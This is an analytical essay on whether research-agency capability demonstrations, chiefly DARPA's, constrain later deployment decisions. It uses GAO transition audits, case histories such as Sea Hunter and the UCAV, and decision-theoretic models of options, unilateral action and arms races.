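# Do capability demonstrations by research agencies foreclose later deployment choices?

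## The claim that building an option is neutral

A research agency is a public body that funds new technology but does not put it into use. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. Britain has a civilian counterpart, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). DARPA describes what it produces as options. It pays for a capability demonstration, a test or trial showing that a system can do something nobody had shown to be possible. The army, the navy or a company then decides whether to put the system to real use, which is called deployment, or fielding if the system is a weapon.

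The neutrality claim is that building an option leaves the later decision to use it as free as it was before. If so, a government can find out whether nearly anything is possible without committing itself to using it. Anyone who objects to a weapon at the research stage can then be told to wait until somebody proposes to field it. If the claim is false, it may be too late to object by then.

### How DARPA works

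DARPA was founded as ARPA on 7 February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Windham and Van Atta in *DARPA—The Innovation Icon*, President Eisenhower first assigned it space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. Most of the space work soon went to NASA, and the other two assignments eventually moved to other parts of the Defense Department. The agency was left with a general mission of preventing technological surprise, to which it later added creating surprises for adversaries.

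DARPA has no laboratories of its own. In 2019 it had a budget of about $3.4 billion and roughly a hundred program managers, most of them on terms of three to five years. A manager proposes a program and, once it is approved, pays teams in companies, universities and government laboratories to do the work. A typical program has a specific technical goal, costs tens of millions of dollars and runs for three to five years, often with several teams trying rival approaches. According to DARPA's (2016) account of its own working culture, managers set milestones for the teams at the outset and stop programs that look unlikely to succeed.

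On paper, DARPA's organization gives it little reason to care what becomes of its inventions. Its *Strategic Plan 2009* says that short tenures and the lack of facilities leave the agency with very few institutional interests apart from innovation. Steve Welby, then deputy director of one of its technical offices, said at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) that when a program ends, the money already spent has no influence on whether DARPA starts another in the same area.

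But the same managers are also mainly responsible for getting their technology into use. One of the questions Welby listed for any proposed program is "What is the transition strategy?", and a manager has to answer it before the work begins.

### From research to deployment

A technology that reaches deployment first passes through research, demonstration, transition and a follow-on program. DARPA mostly handles the first two stages. Its prototypes are proofs of concept, and Welby told the workshop that programs aim to remove the main technical risks, not to deliver a refined product. Transition is the handover to an organization that will develop, buy or use the technology. For its most mature systems, DARPA signs an agreement with the receiving service that sets out who will do what. The follow-on program is the funded effort to turn the demonstrated system into a usable one. When a military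 service pays for that effort from its own budget, the Pentagon calls it a "program of record". One manager told DARPA that getting from demonstration to use may take five or ten years, and many projects fail during this period, which people in the field call the "valley of death".

In *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a study done under contract to the agency, Richardson (2001) sorted the products that transitioned in the 1990s by route. About 60 percent went straight to a service's purchasing organization, another 30 percent went through a company that invested its own money first, and the remaining 10 percent went through a military laboratory. These percentages cover only products that transitioned, so they don't show how many did not. Richardson counted a product as transitioned once a major development program had adopted it, whether or not anyone ever fielded the result.

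Welby's own example was an unmanned combat aircraft, the UCAV. DARPA started with a concept in 1994, and the program manager spent about four years discussing it with possible users, contractors and government laboratories. The Air Force became a partner. Four companies competed for a year on designs and analysis, then DARPA moved on to prototypes and the riskiest technical problems, such as flying several aircraft together and giving them new tasks in the air. By 2000 the Navy was interested enough to join, which added the problem of carrier launches and landings. In 2003 the effort became a joint program office, still managed by DARPA, to prepare a formal military acquisition. The designers altered the aircraft to suit what the services now wanted.

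Two services had joined the project, and its design had begun to change to suit their needs, well before the question of fielding came up. The "later decision" in the neutrality claim is a series of smaller decisions, and DARPA is involved in several of them.

### The claim in its proponents' words

DARPA has for years described its work as providing options. Its 2009 plan says that it "supplies technological options for the entire Department", and *Driving Technological Surprise* (2013) says that the purpose of its unconventional thinking is "to create better options for the future". When DARPA's director, Steven Walker, met reporters in March 2018, he said that the agency was "giving DoD options", according to a photo caption that paraphrases him in the Department of Defense's *DARPA Chief Describes Promising Future Technologies*. But Walker also told the reporters that DARPA had pushed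 for a bigger hypersonics effort in that year's budget. In *Technology That Matters*, an article for the agency's sixtieth anniversary, Scott Reed, a transition specialist on the director's staff, explains that DARPA proves that something is "operationally possible", then leaves others to mature it and moves on to the next hard problem.

These people imply, without saying outright, that the later decision stays as free as before when they use the word "option", since an option is something one can decline.

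Edward Teller, the physicist who later became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, made a moral argument for separating scientists' work from decisions about its use. In July 1945, less than two weeks before the first atomic test, he replied to Leo Szilard, a fellow physicist who objected to immediate military use of the bomb they had both worked toward. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, argued that the accident of having worked the weapon out "should not give us the responsibility of having a voice" in its use. He wrote that this responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that the scientists' duty was to get the facts to them. A later and better-known statement, which Today in Science History's *Edward Teller* reproduces without date or source, makes the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. According to that statement, scientists find out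 how the laws of nature work and how those laws can serve human will, but it is "not the scientist's job to determine" whether the country should construct the bomb or use it.

In his hydrogen bomb statement, Teller leaves even the decision to construct the weapon to the public and its representatives. A DARPA demonstration, by contrast, often involves constructing a weapon, or something close to it, and leaves only the decision to field it to others.

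A bigger difficulty is that Teller was answering the question of who *ought* to decide, while the neutrality claim is about whether the builders' work alters the decision. Teller apparently thought both that scientists should have no special vote and that their work had already tilted the result. In his letter to Szilard, he wrote, "The more decisive a weapon is the more surely it will be used", and added that no agreements would help. He ended by comparing talk of restrictions to an attempt to tie a ghost by its little toe to the bottle that scientists had just helped it escape. The letter therefore supports the division of labor between building and deciding, but it offers little support for the claim that building is neutral.

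### Two meanings of "neutral"

The neutrality claim is that demonstrating a technology does not change the chance that someone will use it, or the terms on which they will. People who call a technology neutral may instead mean that it has no built-in values, and that whoever uses it is responsible for the good or harm that results. Historical evidence can count for or against the claim about use, but it cannot settle a dispute about values.

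Whether a technology is neutral and whether demonstrating it affects later deployment are separate questions. The Blast Gauge, a small sensor that soldiers wear to measure their exposure to explosions, seems fairly value-free, but its demonstration made a large difference to its use. DARPA reports that a university team developed it in 11 months for about $1 million, and that more than 11,000 deployed personnel were wearing one by February 2013. Conversely, designers build a bomber for war from the start, but a government may still decline to buy it after watching the test flights.

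Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, dispute the belief that "basic" research stands apart from its military uses, which is related to the idea that technology has no values built in. They assembled 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. One fellowship call defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, then requires that it relate to long-term national security needs. Another offers basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Widder and colleagues argue that the label shields researchers from moral questions about what their work is for. Their argument is persuasive about what the funders hope to get, but the calls are not evidence of what the services did afterwards, because they come years before there is a system to accept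 or refuse.

### Changing minds

DARPA also says that its work changes minds, which fits poorly with the talk of options. The Hertz Foundation's *5 Questions for DARPA Director Steve Walker* (2019) quotes the agency's 2018 report to Congress as saying that perhaps its most important effect is "to change people's minds as to what is possible". In its 2009 plan, DARPA made both claims in one sentence, writing that demonstrations could provide a future commander with options and also "change minds about what is technologically possible today".

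A demonstration can change minds and still be neutral. If an admiral keeps buying crewed ships because of a mistaken belief that no ship can cross an ocean without a crew, that is hardly a free choice. A demonstration that corrects the mistake leaves the admiral better placed to choose. If demonstrations changed minds only by correcting such mistakes, DARPA could fairly say that it informs decisions without interfering with them.

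However, the agency's aims go beyond showing feasibility. The same sentence of the plan also refers to how the military could meet its current and future objectives, which is a belief about use. Collins lists building acceptance within the services as one of the managers' arduous tasks, along with changing the services' culture, operations and doctrine (a military's official account of how it intends to fight). A manager who does this goes beyond reporting test results and argues for a particular answer to the question that DARPA is supposed to leave to others.

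DARPA's leaders make these statements largely to the people who fund the agency. Walker (2017), in *Defense Innovation and Research*, told Senate appropriators that the agency's job was in large part "to change what's possible". An agency asking for money has every reason to exaggerate its influence. It also has reason to sound modest about who decides, since the military services dislike having their choices made for them. So neither claim is worth much without cases to support it.

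### What would count as foreclosure

Foreclosure is a loss of freedom in the later decision, and it comes in degrees. At the mild end, refusing becomes harder because there is now a working prototype to abandon and people will ask why. Refusal can also come later, after a service has budgeted money and contractors have hired staff, or it can cover fewer uses. DARPA's CRASH program funded computer components that resist attack, and one of its university teams founded a company on the research. Walker told the senators that this led to HP's 2015 announcement of printers with the protective software inside. If the Pentagon had then rejected the technology for its own systems, the printers would still have had it. At the far end, refusal is impossible in practice, for instance because the technology has so many owners that no single body can decide against its use.

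The neutrality claim is about whether the choice to deploy stayed free, not whether it was a good one. DARPA also paid for a robotic arm for amputees, and few people would object if the demonstrations made that arm harder to withhold from veterans.

Whether a demonstration was neutral depends on what would probably have happened without it. In a trivial sense, no demonstration that leads to deployment is neutral, since nobody can field what nobody knows how to build. The useful question is how much harder the demonstration makes it for a service to go without the system. Before the demonstration, a service goes without it by doing nothing, but afterwards it may have to decide against the system and give its reasons.

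Two naval programs show how the answers can differ. Collins traces the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile to 2008, when other countries' missiles were outranging American ones and a Pacific Fleet commander declared an urgent need and approached DARPA. Flight tests began in 2013, and the Navy made the missile a program of record in 2015. Because demand was already strong, the Navy would probably have bought some longer-range missile anyway, and DARPA mainly affected how soon it arrived and how it was designed. Sea Hunter, a 132-foot ship that sails without a crew, met reluctance at first. When DARPA launched the project in 2010, many people thought hunting submarines with such a vessel was "a leap too far". By 2018 the Navy's research office had taken over the prototype, and Congress had approved money for a second.

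Sea Hunter looks like the better example of a demonstration changing a decision, but even there the inference is shaky. John Murphy, who led the handover for DARPA, told Collins that the Navy changed its mind because the program matured and because unmanned vehicles of every kind were coming into use on land, in the air and under water. The spread of unmanned vehicles might have been enough by itself a few years later.

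DARPA chooses projects by looking for important advances that are "unlikely to happen without the agency's support". When a project meets that standard, the decision to deploy would not have come up for years without the demonstration, so DARPA bears more of the responsibility for what follows. The demonstration changed little if somebody else would soon have shown the same thing. DARPA therefore cannot easily take credit for a breakthrough while denying any effect on its use.

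A service may deploy a system after a demonstration for reasons it already had, so the order of events does not show that the demonstration influenced the decision. A refusal does not prove that the choice stayed free either, because refusing may have been much harder than if nobody had built the system.

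## When an extra option can leave the chooser worse off

The neutrality claim rests on the general idea that people can always ignore an option they do not want. The course notes in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* explain that an extra option makes those who want it better off and leaves everyone else no worse off. This assumes free disposal, meaning that people can discard what they don't want without any loss.

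A single rational chooser who picks the best item from a list cannot do worse when the list gets longer, because all the earlier items are still on it. Much the same holds for information. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the rule that nobody should turn down free information as part of the lore of decision theory, since at worst the information leaves them where they started. A capability demonstration supplies both an option and information, so a government in full control of the result seems to risk only the cost of the test.

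Suppose a government is considering a weapon whose deployment would bring a gain of 100 with probability 0.3 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.7. Without more information, deploying it would be worth 30 − 140 = −110 on average, so the government would not deploy it. If a demonstration first reveals whether deployment would bring the gain or the loss, the government can deploy the weapon only when it would bring the gain. The option is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, before subtracting the cost of the test.

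Let q be the probability that somebody deploys the weapon even though the demonstration has shown it to be bad. The value of the option is then 30 − 140q, which is negative when q exceeds about 0.21, or slightly more than one bad weapon in five.

The break-even value of q depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 200, a q of just over 0.02 would cancel the gain.

### Builders who do not decide

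The standard result assumes that whoever builds an option also decides whether to use it. According to Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Leo Szilard worked hard between 1935 and 1942 to get atomic bomb research done, but other people decided whether to use the bomb.

For someone in that position, q can be high without anyone making a mistake. A weapon that leaves the country 200 worse off might still be worth 10 to the service that operates it, if it brings a larger budget or a new mission. Deploying it would then be rational for the service, even though it is bad for the country. Teller would presumably have answered that the people's judgment should prevail over a scientist's, but that helps only if the people make the decision, rather than an organization with its own interests.

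### Thieves and copies

An option can also harm the person who has it by attracting others who want to use it. The philosopher David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, discusses Gerald Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store who is better off unable to open the safe. If the cashier can open it, robbers have a reason to bring a gun, because they know that opening the safe is the wise choice at gunpoint. The cashier can therefore choose correctly at every step and still wish that the manager had kept the combination.

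Someone who steals a weapon or a piece of software gains the option to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies could not at the time stop a determined state from stealing their models. They cite a five-level security framework on which observers generally placed the companies at level two or three. Competitors can also recover part of a model's ability without breaking in, by training their own system on its answers. Even when nobody steals or copies anything, a public demonstration shows everyone watching that the capability is achievable.

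Even a builder who would never misuse the weapon can't set q to zero, because q has to cover everyone who ends up with the weapon, including people who get it decades later.

### Options that change the chooser

Velleman argues that a legal right to euthanasia can harm patients even if they never choose wrongly, because it takes away the possibility of staying alive by default. He compares this to a dinner invitation. Once you have been invited, you can stay away only by declining, and the host may want to know why. He thinks duelling worked in a similar way. Where duelling was legal, a man who refused to fight lost his honor, so having the option created the reason to take it.

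A military service that has to give its reasons for refusing a demonstrated system has lost the same kind of default.

An extra option can also harm the chooser by tempting them. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) models a person who chooses a set of options today and picks from it tomorrow, when an inferior option may be tempting. Such a person can strictly prefer a smaller set that leaves the tempting option out. In the model, resisting temptation also makes the person worse off, so the option can do harm even if it is never chosen. A similar problem can arise in a government, even though it isn't one person, because governments change hands and the ministers who approve a demonstration may not be the ones who decide whether to deploy.

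A demonstration can also mislead officials. In the worked example, it reveals everything that matters, but a real missile test shows whether the missile hits the target and reveals little about whether fielding it would be wise. If officials take technical success as evidence of both, they will sometimes deploy a bad weapon because they believe it is a good one.

According to Wheeler, defenders of the standard result reply that supposed exceptions involve a hidden drawback, which the usual method can handle once it is made explicit. That seems right, but it defends the theorem and not the neutrality claim, which is true only if refusing the option actually has no drawback.

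### Many holders, each able to act alone

Things get worse when several parties hold the option and any one of them can use it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of agents who all want the common good. Each estimates the value of some action, with random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, it takes only one sufficiently optimistic agent to cause the harm. When each has an independent probability p of making that mistake, the probability that at least one of N agents does so is

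P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's example, the action has a true value of −1, and the agents' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent mistakenly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

The same formula gives q in the worked example. Suppose each holder has only a 0.05 chance of deploying a weapon that the demonstration has shown to be bad.

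| Holders | q | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 0.40 | −26.2 |

With five holders, each of whom behaves well 95 percent of the time, it would have been better if nobody had built the weapon.

The calculation depends on the holders' mistakes being independent. If they all read the same test report and trust the same experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the danger from five holders is lower than the table shows. On the other hand, one government's mistaken deployment can lead to more if it frightens other governments into following.

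Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Capable parties could demand stronger evidence the more of them there are, or they could vote and respect the result. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines. But Bostrom and colleagues also point out that if only capable parties vote, supporters of the project will be overrepresented, because some of those who thought it a bad idea will never have developed the capability. This matters for a research agency because a demonstration helps determine who is capable.

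A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without permission have mostly done good. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that much of what people now recognize as progress came from mavericks, and that a rule of conformity might not have improved history on balance. They add that the successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some unilateral action was a useful corrective. The objection is a good one against applying the rule to science in general. It is weaker for weapons, because one wrong deployment can do far more harm than a maverick's failure to act.

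### Schelling on giving up options

Sometimes a party gains by making itself unable to do something. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Once the seller sees the bet, $16,000 is the best price the seller can get, so the buyer gets a cheaper house by having made their own options worse.

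Promises work in a similar way. A company benefits from its legal "right" to be sued, even though it looks like a burden, because without it nobody would lend the company money. Schelling also mentions two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes. If neither can trust the other's word, they may have to destroy the island's usefulness.

A government that has never demonstrated a weapon can promise somewhat more credibly not to field it, because breaking the promise would take years of work that others might notice. After a successful demonstration, the government could break the promise much sooner, so a rival has more reason to prepare for that.

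However, giving up an option helps only if the other side can see and understand that it's gone. Otherwise, the buyer's tactic is what Schelling calls "a needless surrender of flexibility." A government that has quietly decided not to do some research will find that hard to show to anyone. Commitment also doesn't always favor restraint. Schelling's driver wins the right of way by speeding up until stopping is impossible, and a state might build a weapon to commit itself in a similar way.

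### "A rival will build it anyway"

The comparison so far has been between building the weapon and a world in which no one has it. Advocates of building often reply that such a world isn't possible. If a rival will develop the capability regardless, the right comparison is with a world in which only the rival has it.

Suppose the rival is certain to build the weapon. If the weapon is a good one, the government loses 50 if the rival has it and the government does not. If it is a bad one, the rival would deploy it with probability 0.2, and the government would then lose 200, as before. Staying out is now worth −(0.3 × 50) − (0.7 × 0.2 × 200) = −43, rather than zero.

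If the government builds too, it gets its gain of 100 in the good case, but now either side may deploy a bad weapon. Suppose the government's own q is 0.3, well above the earlier limit of 0.21. The chance that at least one side deploys a bad weapon is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and building is worth 30 − 140 × 0.44, or about −32. This is still better than the −43 from not building, and building remains the better choice until q reaches about 0.40. Yet both governments would have preferred that neither build, which is worth zero to each.

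Building is the better choice because it brings an expected gain of 30 and avoids an expected penalty of 15 for lacking a good weapon. The rival's own recklessness lowers the government's expected payoff by 28 whether it builds or not, so it has little effect on the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines an extreme case in a model of the race to build human-level AI. If a disaster would ruin both sides equally and the loser of the race gets almost nothing, the size of the disaster does not affect either side's decision, and rational players deploy even when they expect a loss. This result assumes that a player's own restraint does almost nothing to prevent the disaster. In the example above, the government's own q still adds about 34 to the expected harm, so that harm still affects its decision.

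The penalty for being without the weapon, set here at 50, matters just as much, and frightened officials are likely to overestimate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The calculation also leaves out the risk of provoking an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if a technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack before anyone acquires it.

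The argument is weakest where it assumes that the rival will build the weapon regardless of what the government does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to treat a rival who is certain to race, but they deny that any real rival is like that. Racing persuades the other side that it must race too, while holding back leaves time for agreements or deterrence. In the example, suppose that the rival is certain to build if the government does, but that restraint lowers the chance to below about 73 percent. Restraint is then the better choice, even if the rival will probably still build the weapon.

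Restraint of this kind depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose development work raises the risk of a disaster for both. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. They may never stop if each finds out too slowly or doubts that the other is rational.

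Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had to guess most of these quantities. Bostrom and colleagues recount that Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, fear of a German bomb led him to confide in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort, because he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the terms of the example, he had set the rival's chance of building too high and q too low.

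How rivals have reacted to tests, as with the hydrogen bomb, is a question for history, and so is the size of q. Slippery-slope arguments against research amount to a claim that q is high, and the neutrality claim to one that it is close to zero. The share of demonstrated systems that reach deployment is not enough to estimate q, because a government that fields every good system and refuses every bad one has a q of zero however many it fields. Estimating q requires finding cases in which people had strong reasons to refuse a system after the demonstration, and seeing how often it went into use anyway.

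## How often demonstrations lead to deployment

Nobody, including DARPA, knows what share of the agency's demonstrations lead to deployment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried to find out in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015). The report covered the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO concluded that some of the technology had reached military users, but it could not report a rate because DARPA defined and recorded its results too inconsistently.

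Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes one of the disagreements, over DARPA-funded research on keeping algae and barnacles off ships' hulls. DARPA counted the work as a transition because it had moved on to further development, but GAO did not because the funding had ended. The Defense Department has no standard definition of a transition, so each agency can choose its own. GAO looked closely at a random sample of ten programs, so one disputed case changes the sample's transition rate by ten percentage points.

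### The available counts

The closest thing to a rate for DARPA comes from Richardson, who traced 18 programs that the agency began in or around fiscal year 1991. By 2001, 12 of them (67 percent) had produced a transition, compared with the roughly 25 percent Richardson had expected. Nine of the 18 were unusually favorable cases, either programs meant to get an existing technology into military equipment or consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of those nine produced a transition, compared with five of the other nine. The search was also unusually thorough. Richardson's earlier list of transitions from the 1990s had included only six of the 12, so DARPA may have been missing many of its own successes.

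But all 12 products were components, materials or techniques, not complete systems such as aircraft or missiles. Two of them went to military laboratories, which develop a technology further before anyone buys it.

GAO has also reviewed several Pentagon programs that are closer to the user than DARPA is. *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) examined Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations, in which troops try out prototypes in realistic exercises. *Defense Technology Development* (2013) covered 20 programs meant to move technology from researchers to users. *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) followed projects, mostly at small companies, that normally had two years and up to $3 million each to finish a product. GAO's most recent count is in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), about a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use.

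| Projects | Transitions | What counted as a transition |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA programs begun around 1991 | 12 of 18 | Adoption in a fielded system or a major development program |
| Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations | 21 of 24 | A formal purchasing program, or continued use of the leftover prototypes |
| 20 transition programs | Over 70% on average | Handover to a purchasing program, to troops, or to another organization for more work |
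| Rapid Innovation Program | 22 of 44 | Adoption by a purchasing program, a military user or a main contractor, or commercial sale |
| Defense Innovation Unit, 2016–2023 | 51% of completed prototypes | Move into production |

The two highest figures look lower when examined closely. A service or defense agency decided to buy more of what it had tested in only 13 of the 24 Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations. GAO found that one of the 21 successes, a project on fighting in cities, tried out 128 items and kept 32 for further evaluation. In another eight projects, the services and agencies decided against acquiring more, but troops went on using the prototypes. These eight projects complicate the neutrality claim because they show that a system can go into use without a service committing to buy it. The program lets troops keep prototypes for about two years after the trial.

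The programs reported the 70 percent rate themselves, and their individual rates ranged from 56 to 86 percent. About a quarter of the projects had gone to test centers, companies and other organizations for further development. Without those, roughly half reached a purchasing program or the troops. The Pentagon's small-business research program, which received about a third of the money, had no usable rate. Most programs stopped tracking projects after handing them over, so they did not know whether anyone used the results. When GAO recommended that the Pentagon require programs to find out, officials replied that tracking hundreds of projects would take too much labor and time.

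Most of these programs also choose technologies that are already well advanced. The Pentagon grades maturity from 1, where basic research starts to become applied, to 9, a system proven in real missions. GAO reported that many of the programs that promise quick results require at least a 6 at the outset, meaning a prototype has already been shown to work in a realistic setting. The rate at which such projects lead to deployment is therefore weak evidence about the riskier work DARPA prefers.

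The Rapid Innovation Program is more useful here because the auditors separated technical failures from successful projects that had no committed user. Of the 22 completed projects that did not transition, six failed to meet requirements or to beat existing equipment, four needed more work, and 12 worked as planned but had no committed user. Counting the projects that did transition, 34 demonstrations succeeded. About a third of those had no committed user when GAO checked, though some may have found one later.

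These figures are enough to reject the technological imperative, the thesis that any weapon that can be built will be deployed, at least as a general rule. They are much weaker evidence that people can refuse a capability they have strong reasons to fear. The successful projects included a launch tube that holds more munitions, a device for recording aircraft vibrations and a better mine-clearing roller, which hardly anyone had a reason to oppose.

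### The valley of death

Many technologies stall between research and purchase because the research agency and the buyer each expect the other to pay for the work in between. The agency stops once it has shown that something is possible. The buyer wants a product that is reliable, tested and ready to manufacture, and usually has a schedule to meet. Richardson found that many of DARPA's customers thought the agency quit too early.

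The budget process widens the gap. A service has to request money well before it can spend it, and officials cannot save this year's spare money for a technology that will be ready later. One Navy project in the Rapid Innovation Program produced an interference filter for military radios, and a prospective user wanted it. Officials failed to get money for it in the 2015 and 2016 budgets, then applied again for 2017.

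Sometimes a technology works but isn't worth adopting. DARPA paid for research on synthetic diamond, which carries heat away from electronics, and the price fell from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The military services still declined to use it because they would have had to re-engineer most of their current systems, and heat was not a critical problem for them. The Navy's chief technology officer told Richardson that technical people tend to believe, mistakenly, that "a perfect demonstration guarantees a transition".

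A declined option may also be unavailable later. In the early 1990s Les Aspin, then secretary of defense, suggested that the Pentagon develop technologies and leave them "on the shelf". Gio Wiederhold, a former DARPA program manager whom Richardson quotes, pointed out that the agency had made no provision for keeping technologies this way. Managers leave, teams break up and companies move on to other work. Richardson expected that the diamond technology would probably still exist when the services needed it, but not in the United States. This makes a demonstration less like an option that a government can hold at no cost until it wants to decide. The risk of losing the technology also gives anyone who favors a system an argument for buying it at once.

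Defense reformers see this as a failure. According to GAO, defense leaders worry that the Pentagon adopts too little commercial technology, too slowly, and outside experts blame officials' limited understanding of new technology, slow purchasing and the difficulty of moving from trial to production. About half of the Defense Innovation Unit's completed prototypes went into production, but the unit still judged that its effect was limited. In 2023 it announced a new plan to get technology into use faster and in larger quantities.

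Few of the unused technologies were rejected after deliberation, so the same figures are less reassuring about foreclosure than they might seem. Money went to higher priorities, or the missions in Iraq and Afghanistan that had created the need wound down. After most of these demonstrations, the services could therefore still stop a project by doing nothing, and apparently nobody had to defend the inaction.

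The reforms aim to reduce this inertia. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may now award it the production contract without holding another competition. This is a sensible way to save time, but it also makes the demonstrated product easier to buy than any alternative. The more such shortcuts there are, the less often inaction will be enough to prevent deployment.

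### Demand before the demonstration

From its ten cases, GAO identified four factors behind successful transitions:

- military or commercial demand for the planned technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest
- close work with the organizations that might take the technology over
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO considered the first two factors the most important, and both were generally evident when a program started. The other two, including the technical success that a demonstration is meant to show, emerged only once the work was under way.

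This suggests that demonstration and deployment often share a cause: demand leads to both, as it apparently did with the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile.

Suppose that the services want half of all proposed systems from the outset, and that demonstrations never change anyone's mind. If the services deploy 80 percent of the systems they want and 20 percent of the rest, half of all demonstrations will lead to deployment, which is close to several of the rates above. Four out of five deployed systems will be ones the services already wanted.

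The Rapid Innovation Program provides some evidence that projects transition more often when they start from what purchasing organizations need. The Navy and the Air Force mostly asked those organizations what they needed, while the Army relied mainly on its scientists. In the Navy and Air Force, 15 of 25 completed projects transitioned, compared with 3 of 10 in the Army. With numbers this small, the gap could be chance, and the Navy and Air Force also managed their handovers more closely. Evidence from DARPA's 1991 programs also fits this pattern. According to Richardson, three of the six that had not transitioned had no clear objective, no transition plan and little or no interest from the services.

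However, the research agency may have helped create the demand that exists at the start of a program. The manager of DARPA's unmanned combat aircraft had spent years talking to possible users before the design competition. An auditor who arrived at that point would have found existing demand, some of which the manager had helped create. Stated demand can also be weak. Every Rapid Innovation project that GAO reviewed had named a purchasing program or potential user at the start, but half of the completed ones failed to transition.

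DARPA's sustained interest is harder to attribute to a shared cause, because it concerns the agency's own persistence. Steve Welby said that money already spent has no influence on whether DARPA starts another program in the same area, and that may be true of each decision. But if transitions are more likely where DARPA keeps returning, several demonstrations together may persuade a service when no single one would have. Or DARPA may keep returning to areas where it knows demand is strong. Ten cases cannot show which explanation is right. That would require comparing systems that the services wanted equally at the outset, only some of which a research agency then demonstrated, and none of these counts does that.

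### Which cases people remember

Richardson found records of 124 unclassified DARPA products that transitioned over forty years, or about three a year. Only six earned the top rating, for having dramatically changed how a military service operates. They included stealth aircraft and the Internet, which are also the usual examples of DARPA's work. Richardson did not try to compile a matching list of failures, and few people write histories of products that the services did not need, such as cheap diamond.

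Anyone who studies only deployed systems will find that a successful demonstration came before every deployment, since a system could hardly be deployed without one. They will probably also find a determined program manager, a contractor with money at stake and a few enthusiastic officers. This doesn't show that these people forced the outcome, because programs that were never deployed may have had them too. The same caution applies to Assault Breaker, DARPA's demonstration of a way to strike tanks far behind the front, and to hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Such cases can show how a demonstration influenced a decision, but not how often that happens.

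Richardson's 1991 programs include failures, so they allow a small check on whether advocates matter. Five of them aimed to get a technology into military equipment quickly. Four succeeded, and each of those had a manager or contractor who kept pushing. The fifth, the diamond program, failed and had no long-term champion. This fits the view that advocates matter, although the diamond program also had the handicap of addressing a problem that the services did not consider urgent.

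Successes also disappear from the record. By the time a technology is deployed, it has often passed through several organizations, DARPA's managers have moved on, and the company selling it may not mention who paid for the early work. Richardson wondered whether the poor records were partly deliberate, because Congress had misread such numbers before.

A count of systems can also miss later uses of their parts. In the 1970s DARPA paid for a rocket belt that was supposed to let soldiers fly. The Army never fielded it, so it would clearly count as a demonstration that led nowhere, but its unusually efficient engine went into the Tomahawk cruise missile.

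## Advocates inside and outside the agency

Among Richardson's 1991 programs, the four that got technology into military equipment quickly each had a manager or contractor who kept pushing for it. People can become advocates through a demonstration program, which pays a company to design something it could later sell and pays engineers to learn a specialty that will be worth more if the work goes on. Officers who take part stake some of their reputation on the result. Together they form a constituency that gains from deployment and can press for it.

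DARPA belongs to this constituency too. In a survey of its own successes, DARPA (1997) wrote that the usual measure of its success was "the transition of its technologies and concepts into military capabilities". By that measure, the agency does better when a service accepts a system, even though DARPA will never operate or sell it. This is hard to reconcile with its later statement that it has very few institutional interests apart from innovation.

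### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic weapons are very fast and can maneuver on the way to their targets. A glide vehicle rides up on a rocket and then coasts, while a hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that burns fuel with oxygen from the air. In 2012 DARPA and the Air Force started a program for each type. Tactical Boost Glide (TBG) led to an Air Force missile, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW). The Hypersonic Air-breathing Weapon Concept (HAWC) led to another, the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM).

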